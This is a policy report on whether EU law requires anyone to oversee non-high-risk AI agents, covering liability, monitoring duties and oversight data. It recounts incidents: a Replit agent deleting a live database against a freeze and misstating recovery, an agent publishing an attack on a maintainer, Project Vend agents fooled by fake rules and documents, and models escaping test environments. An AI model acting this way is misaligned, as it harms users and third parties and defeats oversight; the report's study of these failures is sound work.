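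The NIS2 Directive, the EU's cybersecurity law for important organisations, mainly covers medium-sized and large ones in listed sectors. Food wholesalers are on the list, so a tomato wholesaler with 80 employees would have to manage security risks, including those from its suppliers, and report significant incidents. The directive could also cover the software firm as a cloud provider if the firm were large enough. A 2024 Commission regulation requires cloud providers to use tools that monitor and log activity on their systems, so that they can detect and respond to incidents. Under the regulation, this monitoring should be automated as far as feasible and run continuously or at regular intervals.

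This is the clearest duty in these laws to monitor a system while it runs. It could help catch an agent that suddenly downloads the whole customer database. But its purpose is network security, and such monitoring would not flag an order for 1,000 crates placed with valid credentials. The small software firm that built the office agent is probably exempt because of its size.

### A deleted database

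Finally, an agent might delete a customer database while tidying up old records. The GDPR treats accidental destruction of personal data as a breach, just like a leak, so the notification duties may apply again. Article 32 also requires organisations, where appropriate, to be able to restore access to personal data in good time after an incident. NIS2 requires organisations within its scope to manage backups. A wholesaler that followed these rules might recover its records within hours, even if nobody had been watching the agent when it deleted them.

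If there is no backup, whether the wholesaler can recover its own loss again depends on its contract with the software firm or on national negligence rules. The new EU law on defective software does not help a business in this situation, although it would help a private person whose agent did the same thing at home.

### The Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a law from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products even if they were not at fault. The injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

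#### Software and its manufacturer

The directive settles an old dispute by including software in its definition of a product, whether the customer installs the software or uses it through the cloud. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, so the software firm would be the manufacturer of its agent.

The model provider may also be liable if its model is a defective component that made the agent defective. The injured person could then claim the full amount from either company. The model provider has a defence if the defect came from the agent's design, for instance if the software firm gave a sound model unlimited permission to delete files. Free and open-source software developed outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a firm that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

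#### When an agent is defective

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including:

- how the manufacturer presents the product
- how people can reasonably be expected to use it
- what happens when it is connected to other products
- its ability to learn or acquire new features after sale

According to a recital, manufacturers should stay liable for harm from a product designed with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour". This makes it hard for a provider to argue that nobody could have predicted what its agent would do. A provider also can't make an unsafe agent safe just by adding a warning.

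Suppose the software firm sells a home version of its agent. A user asks it to sort 4,000 family photographs into folders, and it deletes them. The user could argue that people are entitled to expect such an agent to ask before it permanently deletes anything. If the user presents a plausible case, the court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence. If the firm doesn't comply, the court must presume a defect. It must also presume one if the user shows that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. In more complex cases, the user may need to show only that a defect is likely, without explaining how the AI works. The firm can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

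If the agent was defective and a fraudster caused the deletion by hiding instructions in an e-mail, the firm could not reduce its liability by blaming the fraudster. It could reduce its liability if the user had been at fault, perhaps by ignoring repeated requests to install a security update.

The high-risk rules also affect product liability, because a court must presume a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a product that lacks legally required logging. Once the high-risk rules apply, a person injured by a high-risk agent might therefore rely on a missing log or stop function. A person injured by a non-high-risk agent cannot, because the AI Act does not require that agent to have either.

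#### Which losses count

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for certain types of damage. The table applies these limits to things an agent might do.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| A private laptop ruined by the agent | Yes |
| A freelancer's own laptop, used for both work and private life | Yes |
| Family photographs deleted without a backup | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
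| Family photographs that the owner can restore free of charge | Usually no material loss |
| The freelancer's client files | No |
| The wholesaler's customer database | No |
| Money spent on unwanted stock | No, because it is purely economic loss |
| A leak of private data | Not by itself, though data protection law may provide compensation |

The directive treats freelancers a little oddly. It covers damage to property unless the property is used exclusively for professional purposes, but it excludes data used for professional purposes even if the owner also uses it privately. The European Parliament and Council say the rule for data is stricter because of the risk of too much litigation.

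These limits exclude claims for nearly everything the office agent is likely to do wrong. The wholesaler cannot claim for its database, the tomatoes or a forged invoice. A worker could claim if a defective warehouse agent sent a forklift into them, but an agent that works only with e-mail and accounts seldom injures anyone.

#### Whether liability encourages supervision

The directive gives manufacturers a reason to monitor agents after the sale, although it does not require anyone to do so and expressly imposes no obligation to provide updates. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the cause is software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. The software firm can usually update a cloud agent at any time, so it remains liable if a new model causes the home version to mishandle files. It cannot exclude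 this liability in its terms of service.

The firm therefore has a financial reason to track failures in the home version and perhaps to add a confirmation step before deletions. It has much less reason to do so for the office version, because the directive does not cover most of what office customers could lose.

The firm also has a "development risk" defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was in its control. It would probably struggle to use this defence for an agent that deletes files by mistake, because that danger is well known. Member states can restrict or remove the defence, and Finland is keeping its long-standing exclusion, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national implementation.

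#### When the directive applies

Member states must bring the rules into national law by 9 December 2026. The rules cover products marketed after 8 December, so they include an agent first sold on 9 December. Reed Smith notes that the original text said "after 9 December" and was corrected. Older products remain under the national laws based on the 1985 directive, and it is less certain whether those laws cover software at all.

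Reed Smith found that by about August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had completed the necessary legislation. Twelve countries had drafts, and five had made no known public progress. If a country misses the deadline, an injured user there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law.

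Agents already on the market may come under the new rules later, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one. The modification can come from a software update or from an AI system's continuous learning. If an update lets a calendar assistant sold last year delete files and make payments, and the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee this, the software firm may have put a new product on the market. A new model that only writes better e-mails would probably not count as a substantial modification.

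## How agents are overseen in practice

The wholesaler is largely free to decide how closely to watch its office agent, but it can use only the controls the software firm has built. Many firms build approval steps, logs and stop buttons though the law doesn't require them to, because customers want them and mistakes are expensive. No public body seems to collect figures on how agents are overseen. The evidence comes from developers' documents, data that AI companies publish about their own products, and failures that somebody chose to report.

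### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, selected from 95 candidates, as they stood on 31 December 2025. To qualify, an agent had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, change things outside itself, and handle general tasks for users who cannot program. It also needed heavy public interest, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that took part in certain industry safety or transparency initiatives. Twelve of the 30 are chat applications, five work mainly through a browser or directly on a device, and 13 are platforms on which businesses set up agents for their own workflows.

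The researchers looked up 45 facts about each agent in public sources but did not test the agents' behaviour. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four agents.

| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No public information about third-party testing | 23 |
| A published safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
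| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Autonomous operation with no documented way to stop it | 4 |
| A "watch mode" for following critical actions live | 5 |
| A detailed record of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |

These are gaps in public documents, and a developer may well have run tests that it never published. The figures on stopping an agent are probably more accurate than those on testing, because a seller has good reason to mention a stop button. Even when a way to stop agents is documented, customers on some business platforms can only stop all their agents at once or withdraw them from service. A wholesaler on such a platform might have to suspend all its purchasing to prevent one bad order.

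The office agent most resembles the agents on these business platforms, which publish the least about safety. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 66% of the safety fields they checked on the platforms, compared with 44% for chat applications. Customers usually decide in advance what triggers an agent and what it may do. The agent then often runs without anyone's involvement, for example whenever a new e-mail arrives. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval.

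The figure on AI disclosure may be out of date, since Article 50 has required such disclosure in the EU since August 2026. The Index also leaves out specialised agents and most small developers, so the firm that built the office agent would almost certainly have been too small to qualify. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) used broader criteria a year earlier and also found plenty of information about what agents can do but little about how developers manage the risks.

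### What people use agents for

Most of the available usage data concern software work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few per cent. The count probably overstates software's share of agents, because a coding agent may edit files dozens of times to finish one task.

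OpenAI's figures suggest that other uses are catching up. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI, and two academics took part as paid contractors. *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that about 20% of Codex's more than five million weekly users were knowledge workers, and that this group was growing more than three times as fast as developers.

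This shift will not bring many more agents under the Act's oversight rules, but it may make agents harder to supervise. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. The wholesaler, for example, has no quick way to test whether a new supplier is honest.

People are also delegating larger tasks, and more of them at once. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. OpenAI estimates that by May 2026, 70.2% of individual users had asked for something that would take a person over an hour. Someone running three such tasks can check the results but cannot follow every step.

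### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on supervision, mainly from its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time of Anthropic's February study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions users did so in over 40%.

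Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from a user's message until the agent stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace approvals with active monitoring, and that a rule requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells agents, so it has an interest in avoiding such a rule, but its interpretation is reasonable. Another possible explanation, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that experienced users may take on harder tasks. Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. Users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%),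 and another 17% of interruptions occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't measure how many mistakes users missed.

Anthropic estimates that a human was involved in some way in 73% of tool calls by agents that customers build on its API, and that only 0.8% of the calls were irreversible. Claude made these classifications and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds. But a person may also review the work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Human involvement was lower for highly complex tasks (67%), where the agent probably had more to decide, than for the simplest ones (87%).

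The average for irreversible actions is a poor guide to office work. At that rate, an office agent that makes 3,000 tool calls a day would take 24 irreversible actions. But the agent in the earlier example makes 40 payments a day, and Anthropic counts even an e-mail to a customer as irreversible, so the real figure would probably be several times higher.

### Automated checks in place of approvals

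Newer data from Anthropic make human approval look much weaker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they seem to scrutinise some decisions.

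An experiment gives better evidence of inattention. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

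The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a clerk who handles an employer's money. But the drop from 17% to 5% is worrying for any workplace that relies on approvals. If the wholesaler asked a clerk to approve all 400 of the agent's daily changes, the clerk would reach the fiftieth prompt after about an hour of an eight-hour day. Reviewing every change would therefore take up the clerk's time and could also make the clerk less careful.

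Claude Code's auto mode passes each tool call through a classifier that sorts actions into safe and risky ones. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In a case Anthropic describes from its own offices, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do.

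Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions included serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users may choose their mode based on the kind of work they are doing.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Willison (2026) agrees that automated checks are better than constant requests for approval. But he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results. For example, he doubts that auto mode could stop an agent from following a software package's instructions to run a second package that steals data. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to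 live systems.

Other companies are also automating oversight. Cursor, which also makes a coding agent, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that only about 7% of chats in its automated mode interrupt the user. Software now does most of the step-by-step oversight in such products.

It is less clear whether these checks would catch ordinary business mistakes. For example, an agent might order ten times too many tomatoes from the usual supplier. That order destroys no data, and the user asked the agent to place orders.

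Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans on 14 August, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Customers can choose another mode, but many people keep the default. The provider's choice may therefore affect how much people oversee these agents more than any law that currently applies to them.

### Project Vend

Anthropic's vending-machine trial, Project Vend, put an agent in charge of a small shop, which is not a listed high-risk use. In the first phase, in 2025, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs used Claude Sonnet 3.7. People restocked the fridge and could challenge the agent's decisions over Slack, a workplace messaging service, but pointing out a mistake did not reliably correct it. When one employee questioned the agent's 25% staff discount, given that nearly all its customers were staff, the agent announced a plan to eliminate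 discount codes but was offering them again within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company used newer models and gave the agent better records, including what it had paid for each item. The company also required the agent to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss became rare, and Anthropic considers the required procedures among the most effective changes.

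The "CEO" agent that supervised it was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the CEO approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic thinks this happened partly because both agents ran on the same model and shared its blind spots. The CEO also had a much broader job than auto mode's classifier, so its poor record does not show that automated oversight is useless. But a company that buys a second agent to watch the first should probably check whether both make the same mistakes.

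People still had to intervene. Both agents were ready to agree a price for a future delivery of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the shop agent tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Another employee pointed out that the agent had no authority to hire anyone.

The trial at the *Wall Street Journal* went worse, with a loss of more than $1,000. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the loss to the improved system with the CEO. But the newspaper itself, in an account republished by To Vima, reports that it happened under the first version, which again used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had no CEO. Nearly 70 journalists had access to the agent. One of them cited a fake company rule to persuade it to stop charging for goods. At about the same time, it approved buying the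 PlayStation 5 and the live fish, and gave both away.

The newer version, with the CEO, arrived after a week and at first refused such requests. Then a reporter produced fake board documents that suspended the CEO's authority and all for-profit sales. The CEO accepted them, and everything became free again. Andon Labs ended the trial after about three weeks.

Several people could have stopped this. A reporter stocked the machine and could read the agents' private conversation, and Andon Labs could shut the agents down. Anthropic had also withheld a payment interface from the agent in its own offices so that a human would be involved in every purchase. If the same limit applied at the newspaper, a person must have completed the order for the PlayStation. But Anthropic wanted to see how the agent would fail, so people may have allowed purchases that a real shop owner would have refused.

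The machines were in the United States and London, outside the EU. Even if one had been in Paris, the Act would not have required anyone to supervise it. The attempt to hire a security officer would probably not have changed this, because nobody had intended the agent for recruitment.

### What incident reports can and cannot show

Project Vend was an experiment, so it cannot replace evidence from agents that people rely on for their work. Public incident databases collect failures of such agents, but mostly from the press, where strange or embarrassing failures get more attention, especially when the victim writes about them online. A wholesaler that loses €900 to a forged invoice will tell its bank and perhaps its software supplier, but not a newspaper. Nobody knows how many agents worked without trouble over the same period, so the databases cannot show how often oversight fails.

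The entries also need careful reading. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) treats Project Vend as an incident because the agent's decisions "directly led to financial loss", even though people were deliberately trying to make the agent fail. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, although the customer got his data back. Individual cases can still show who had the power to stop an agent and who took responsibility afterwards.

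### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day he found it had deleted a live company database despite his freeze on all changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told him that he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data manually.

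The agent could write code and had enough access to the live database to delete it. Lemkin had told it to change nothing, but no technical lock seems to have enforced the freeze. He could have prevented the deletion only by cutting off the agent's access or catching the command before it ran. Replit was in a better position to prevent it, because it could keep the agent away from live data while the agent was still developing an application.

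Replit did so within days. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent can only plan. NDTV reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit took responsibility publicly, although it had good commercial reasons to, since many potential customers were watching.

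The AI Act would not have required any of these safeguards for a coding agent, even if the customer had been in the EU. If the database contained personal data, the GDPR's rules on security and recovery could have applied to both the customer and Replit. Separating the databases would work even when nobody is watching the agent.

### An agent without a known operator

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent then researched him and published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name.

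The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own machines. The agent had its own blog and an account on the code-sharing site GitHub, and could publish on both without approval. At first, nobody claimed it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh warned that one person with a hundred such agents could harass thousands of people with "zero traceability".

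The operator eventually came forward anonymously. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a copy of Shambaugh's later post, includes the operator's explanation. The operator called running the agent a "social experiment" and said they supervised it mostly through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment from someone on GitHub, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

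Nobody can verify this account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% probability that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. The agent's instructions included "Don't stand down", but the agent could edit them, and the operator claimed not to know when that line had appeared.

The operator could have stopped the agent at any time, but left it running for six days after the post. GitHub could have suspended the agent's account. The companies whose models it used could have cut off access, but the operator had switched between several providers, so none of them saw all of the agent's activity. The account stopped posting after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down. The agent had posted an apology, and the operator offered one that Shambaugh considered half-hearted, but no one took responsibility under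 their own name.

If the operator had lived in the EU and run the agent purely as a hobby, the AI Act's duties for deployers would not have applied. A business would have been a deployer, but would still have had no duty to supervise a coding agent. A notice that the agent was an AI would have made little difference, because Shambaugh had rejected its code because it was an AI. The Commission's July guidelines are more relevant because they say an agent should also name the person it acts for, but an operator who wants to stay anonymous could ignore them. Shambaugh might have had a claim for defamation, but he would first have needed to find out whom to sue.

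## Whether anyone must oversee a non-high-risk agent

The person responsible for an agent can mean the one who pays for the harm it causes, the one legally required to watch it while it works, or the one able to stop it, and these may be different people. When the office agent orders 1,000 crates of tomatoes instead of 100, the wholesaler pays for them. The wholesaler could have prevented the order by limiting the agent's access to the supplier's account, but no law required anyone there to watch the agent. Someone can also have a duty to watch an agent without the power to stop it, such as a night clerk whose employer tells them to monitor a dashboard with no stop button.

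This ambiguity explains some of the disagreement about agents. Lawyers who say the deployer is responsible usually mean that the deployer will pay damages. That can be true even when nobody is required to oversee the agent, which may be what critics mean when they say nobody is responsible.

### The argument for a gap

The argument that the law leaves a gap has four premises:

1. The AI Act attaches no duty of human oversight to what the agent does, because its use is in no high-risk category.
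2. The model provider's duties cover only systemic risk.
3. Other laws mostly take effect after something has gone wrong.
4. The oversight that companies provide voluntarily is uneven.

If the three legal premises are true, nobody has a general duty to oversee a non-high-risk agent. If voluntary oversight is also uneven, some of these agents operate without any oversight.

This is a gap only if somebody ought to have the duty, which the four premises do not establish. Companies run spreadsheets and stock-control programs unattended every night, and few people think the law should stop them. Those who deny that there is a gap mostly dispute this unstated fifth premise.

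### How well the premises hold

It is fairly certain that no one has a duty to oversee an agent that only orders stock or pays invoices. This is less certain for agents closer to the listed high-risk uses. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a March 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. The share may be lower now, because the legislature had not yet settled the final text. But they also give examples that are still unclear, such as an agent that trains a company's staff on the job. This may or may not count as vocational education, so a company with such an agent could have oversight duties from December 2027 without realising it.

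*Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* (Faroldi, 2026), a policy brief from the University of Pavia, gives an unusually thorough defence of the premise about model providers. Faroldi, who served on a working group for the Code of Practice, argues that product-style risk assessment needs a stable intended purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses, and a workable estimate of how likely and how severe each harm is. One can list the ways to misuse a coffee machine, but a coding agent can chain actions in ways its developer never anticipated, and it can change the likelihood of harm by changing its surroundings, for example by sending an e-mail or modifying a file.

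The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models do not depend on an intended purpose, but Faroldi argues that they do not solve the problem, because the definition of systemic risk refers to "reasonably foreseeable negative effects". The provider must therefore still identify harms in advance, even though the model's possible behaviour is open-ended. Faroldi also thinks the Code of Practice's safeguards suit a tool that answers a request and then stops. An agent can manipulate someone through a series of messages that would each pass a filter, and filters cannot remedy loss of control if the agent has learned to get round them.

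Some of this is overstated. The Act's definition also covers "actual" effects, and the Code requires monitoring after release, so the provider must do more than forecast effects. A filter that a model might evade can still be useful alongside other safeguards.

In any case, the model rules do not require anyone to oversee the wholesaler's office agent, because they address systemic risks, and an unwanted lorry-load of tomatoes is not one. Even if the Commission adopted every improvement to the Code that Faroldi wants, the agent could still have no supervisor.

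The premise about other laws is true only because of the word "mostly". Data protection law can in effect require a check on outgoing files, and network security law requires some companies to monitor their systems. Negligence law is a more serious problem for the argument. In general, a business that fails to take reasonable care must compensate the people it harms, and a court might decide that reasonable care included checking the agent's work. That duty exists before the harm occurs, although a court applies it only afterwards.

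But negligence law does not specify in advance how much checking by the wholesaler is enough. It also varies between countries, and in Germany it generally does not compensate for purely financial loss outside a contract. So no law sets out a general duty to watch an office agent, but the wholesaler still has some legal obligations before anything goes wrong.

There is plenty of evidence that voluntary oversight is uneven. Some agents have no documented way to stop them, and some testers approved clearly dangerous commands. But nobody knows how often unwatched agents cause harm, and a company may reasonably leave an agent unwatched if the agent can only read a calendar.

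### The case that nothing is missing

The legislature meant to leave most AI systems alone, as the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* confirms. On this view, the AI Act intentionally leaves the office agent without a compulsory supervisor. The Act does not require the wholesaler to check a human purchasing clerk's orders either, though a clerk can also misread a delivery note. A general duty to oversee agents would also be expensive. Gardhouse and colleagues, who are critical of the Act, accept that effective oversight can impose significant costs and undermine the main reason for using an agent.

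The deployer also has a good reason to supervise its agent voluntarily, because it remains legally responsible for what the agent does. In a hypothetical example, a wholesaler's clerk spends 12 minutes a day checking the agent's riskiest payments. Over 250 working days, that takes 50 hours and costs €2,000 at €40 an hour. If the checks prevent €3,000 in losses a year, a sensible wholesaler will pay for them even if no law requires it. It can also adjust them after one bad order, which no legislature could do. A florist whose agent handles six small orders a week might reasonably skip the checks.

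The law may also already cover the agents most likely to end up doing sensitive work, because the Commission's draft guidelines would treat many broadly marketed assistants as high-risk unless their providers consistently exclude sensitive uses.

The Commission says its existing rules suffice. When it said in September 2026 that "everything" was in place, it was referring to the providers of advanced models, but it has since said much the same about agents. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports the EU's argument that the Act is powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and mitigate risks, under threat of large fines or even bans. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said on 9 October that the rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents. She said so again at a summit in Dublin the following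 week, as Jahangir notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026).

In a speech described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), she praised the Act as a basis for dealing with AI bots and mentioned agents that had escaped their environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people. An agent that follows its instructions but orders too much stock is a different and less dramatic problem. Still, the Commission's statements are coherent when read together. Model providers deal with the dangers of very capable models, the high-risk rules protect people in sensitive fields, and ordinary law deals with everything else.

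Some members of the European Parliament disagree. In Jahangir's interview, Uuk, who works for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, says that Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss see gaps in the legislation, because neither people nor businesses are fully protected when large AI companies' experiments go wrong. They too are mainly concerned with the laboratories. Jahangir also discusses renewed calls for EU liability rules now that the Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. Such rules might help a victim find someone to pay, but would not by themselves require anyone to oversee an agent.

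Even adequate rules need staff to enforce them. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, spread across six units with many other tasks. By comparison, METR, a private organisation that tests frontier models almost exclusively for the risks they pose as agents, employed 30 people.

### Many hands

The main reply to defenders of the current rules is that the deployer's self-interest is not enough, because an agent's behaviour depends on too many companies. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem", in which responsibility, control and knowledge are so divided that nobody sees all the risks or is fully responsible for them.

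Suppose the office agent pays a forged invoice. The model tends to treat official-sounding messages as genuine. The software firm set the approval limit at €1,000, so the €950 invoice needed no approval. Another company's e-mail connector removed the warning that the message came from outside. The wholesaler's clerk assumed the product checked bank details. The model's developer, the software firm, the connector's maker and the clerk could each have prevented the payment, but none of them did anything obviously unreasonable.

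The Act places especially few duties on the company that makes the e-mail connector. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the makers of an agent's tools are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act. For high-risk systems, the Act requires contracts that make such suppliers share information, but it does not require them for the office agent.

Despite the many-hands problem, the wholesaler has borne the €950 loss and must decide whether to pursue anyone else for it. But it doesn't know how to prevent the next loss. The model provider may know that its model treats official-sounding messages as genuine, but the wholesaler decides which mailbox the agent reads. Gardhouse and colleagues note that some American software providers have shifted risk management onto their users, which works badly when the users have little practical control. The threat of a loss encourages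 the wholesaler to take care, but it doesn't help the clerk know what to look for.

The argument from self-interest is weakest when outsiders bear the loss. In the example above, checks costing €2,000 prevented €3,000 of losses. Suppose the clerk checks the agent's messages to customers instead, and €1,800 of the €3,000 would have fallen on customers who never claim it back. The checks would still save more than they cost overall, but the wholesaler would spend €2,000 to save itself €1,200.

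A deployer sometimes profits from its agent's mistakes. If the agent wrongly refuses 300 customers an €8 refund each, the wholesaler keeps €2,400, and hardly anyone will go to court over €8. A consumer authority or association could act, but it would first have to notice the pattern. The AI Act gives individuals no right to sue. These customers can complain to a market surveillance authority, but the Act contains few rules that an office agent could have broken.

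The deployer's self-interest is a reasonable substitute for a legal duty when the deployer bears the loss and knows enough to prevent it, but a poor one when strangers bear the loss or another company has the relevant knowledge.

### Who pays, watches and can stop the agent

How much is missing depends on who runs the agent and whom it affects.

| Agent | Who pays for harm | Who must watch | Who can stop it | Is there a gap? |
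|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's own agent | Usually the laboratory | The laboratory, but only for systemic risk | The laboratory | Yes for ordinary mistakes; disputed for tests |
| The office agent | The wholesaler first | Nobody in general | The wholesaler, the software firm and the model provider | Yes, mainly for harm to outsiders |
| A private person's open-source agent | That person, if a victim can find them | Nobody | That person, and sometimes a platform or model provider | Yes, and the widest |
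| Agents of several firms | Each firm, for its own agent's dealings | Nobody, for their combined effects | Each firm, but only its own agent | Yes, for harm that no single agent causes |

### A laboratory's own agent

Of these operators, only a laboratory that sells an agent built on its own systemic-risk model has a general duty under the Act to monitor anything. The duty does not cover every purchase or e-mail, so a customer's ordinary losses are in much the same position as the wholesaler's. But one company has the knowledge and can stop the agent, which removes much of the many-hands problem.

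The law is less clear when the laboratory is testing an agent it has not released. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that the Commission may open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January over the summer's escapes. The sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, even though the Act exempts research. The Commission itself said only that it was assessing the companies' replies to its questions. Constantin reports that the Commission has asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

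Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, doubts that there is consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models, because the Act is built around products that companies place on the market. Gori also warns that a manufacturer might avoid product liability by arguing that the product left its control against its will. It is unsettled whether a court should accept this argument without asking what the manufacturer did to prevent the loss of control.

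If the Commission's reading prevails, the laboratory has a duty to manage the risk of escape from the start of training. If the lawyers who rely on the research exemption are right, companies could test some of the most capable agents in existence without anyone having that duty under the Act. That gap would be more dangerous than the one around the office agent, although it does not depend on whether the agent's use is high-risk. A duty also helps only if the company fulfils it. Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

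### The office agent

Three companies can stop the office agent, but none of them has a general duty to check whether it needs stopping.

The legislature hardly needs to fill this gap to cover the wholesaler's own losses. A business that gives software access to its bank account can reasonably look after its own money, provided the software firm sells it usable controls. The gap is real for customers who lose refunds or people the agent misleads, because they did not choose the agent, cannot see what it is doing and cannot stop it.

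### A private person's open-source agent

Even the parts of the law that apply to the wholesaler mostly do not apply when someone runs an open-source agent at home as a hobby. The hobbyist has no deployer duties under the AI Act, and the volunteers who wrote the agent's software are usually exempt from product liability.

Data protection law has an exception for purely personal activity, but the Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that it does not cover publishing information about people on the open internet. A hobbyist whose agent publishes a blog post about a named stranger may therefore have the same data protection duties as a business, though few hobbyists will know this.

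The hobbyist can still stop the agent and may have to pay for the harm under national law. But a victim has to identify the hobbyist first, and the software maintainer whom an agent attacked online in February 2026 never learned its operator's name. This is the most complete of the four gaps, because there may be nobody to compensate the victim, nobody required to supervise the agent, and only an anonymous person able to stop it. A duty to supervise would do little unless someone could also identify the person who had it.

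### Agents of several firms

The office agent may also deal with other companies' agents, for example by negotiating prices with a supplier's sales agent and then booking a lorry through a haulier's. In the brief *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren, a policy fellow at the Canadian AI institute Mila who also works for Microsoft AI, describes three ways such dealings can go wrong. Agents may fail to coordinate even when they share a goal, as when the tomatoes arrive before anyone has booked cold storage. They may harm each other or third parties because their goals conflict. They may also collude, for instance by keeping prices high for customers.

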